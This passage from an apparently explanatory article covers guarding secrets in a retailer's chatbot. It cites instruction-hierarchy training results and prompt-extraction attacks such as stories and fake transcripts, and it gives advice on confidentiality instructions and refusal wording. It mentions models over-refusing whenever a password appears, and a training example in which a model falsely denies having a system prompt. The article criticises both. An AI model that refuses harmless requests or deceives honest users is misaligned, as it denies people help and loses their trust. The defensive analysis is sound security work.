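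A model could score well in such training by refusing whenever it sees a password, so Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. Training without those tasks raised robustness slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 0.950 to 0.831.

The researchers paid the 127 human testers mentioned earlier, with bounties for success. The testers still beat the trained model in 11.7% of tasks. When a second copy of the model checked the replies, they beat it in 7.1%, although the improvement could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

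In tests with fixed attacks, extra defences helped the trained model less than the original. For example, repeating the operator's rule after the user's message made the original model more robust and only slightly less able. With the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some defences reduced both. But when the attacker was a model that learned from its failures, checking the replies reduced the attacker's success. The retailer should therefore test the complete assistant, including its filters.

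*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposed training with five ranks and heavier penalties for more serious violations. Extra ranks could help the retailer distinguish staff from customers, but only if its application assigned them after users logged in.

Operators usually can't do this training themselves, so the main drawbacks for them are the price of a newer model and some unnecessary refusals. The protection is never complete, and it can change when the developer updates the model.

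### Word the instruction and the refusal so that they confirm nothing

Confidentiality instructions are weak but worth including. They are easy to add, and in the PRISM tests one of them cut the leak rate from 71.2% to 49.3%. The hierarchy also protects a fact only if an instruction covers it, because otherwise the model breaks no rule by disclosing it.

The risk of false confidence is a good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "never reveal this code", but it doesn't justify leaving the instruction out. An operator who has written it may feel that the code is safe and leave the code in the prompt, where a leak rate of 49.3% would be a disaster. OWASP makes a similar argument about system prompts in general. The retailer can write the instruction last, after moving everything it can elsewhere, and then ask whether the business could tolerate the whole prompt being published.

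A confidentiality instruction should name a category and omit the secret. For example, it can say "do not discuss unreleased products" instead of "do not mention the November launch", which puts the launch date in the prompt.

Refusals also need care, because they can reveal information. Gandalf's long instruction made the model answer any suspicious question with a set sentence saying that the user seemed to want the password and wouldn't get it. This confirms that a password exists. Because the sentence appears only when a question comes close to the subject, the player can also learn from it which questions are on the right track.

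False denials are also a poor way to protect information. In one of Wallace and colleagues' training examples, a user asks about the first message in the chat, and the model replies that the user's question is the first message. This reply hides the system prompt by misleading an honest user. If an assistant denied the launch, a customer who later learned about it would have reason to distrust everything else the assistant said.

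The fixed reply suggested earlier for guesses about the launch could be "I can't discuss future products, but I can help with anything on sale now." The assistant should use it whether or not a launch is planned. Customers with innocent questions will find it unhelpful, and the model may still depart from it in a long conversation.

### The retailer's assistant, redesigned

| Information | Where it goes | What replaces the model's judgement | Remaining risk |
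|---|---|---|---|
| Staff discount code | Out of the prompt; the checkout applies the discount | Staff login | A stolen or shared login |
| Launch date | Out of the prompt and the documents the assistant can search | Nobody can get it through the customer chat | A delivery schedule or draft web page that someone forgot to remove |
| Names, addresses and orders | The order database | The tool returns only the logged-in customer's records | An open session on a shop tablet, or a stolen password |
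| Tone and returns policy | The system prompt | None needed | Somebody publishes the prompt |

If the model doesn't have the discount code, a customer can't get it by sending a story or a fake transcript. The worst result is that the model invents a code and the customer is annoyed when it fails at the till. A store manager whose login is down can't get the code from the model either, and still has to phone the help desk.

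The press officer still needs the launch date and might want an assistant that can help with the announcement. The retailer should give the press team a separate assistant behind the staff login. If customers and the press team shared one assistant that had the date in every conversation, keeping the date secret would again depend on how the model responded to the next customer.
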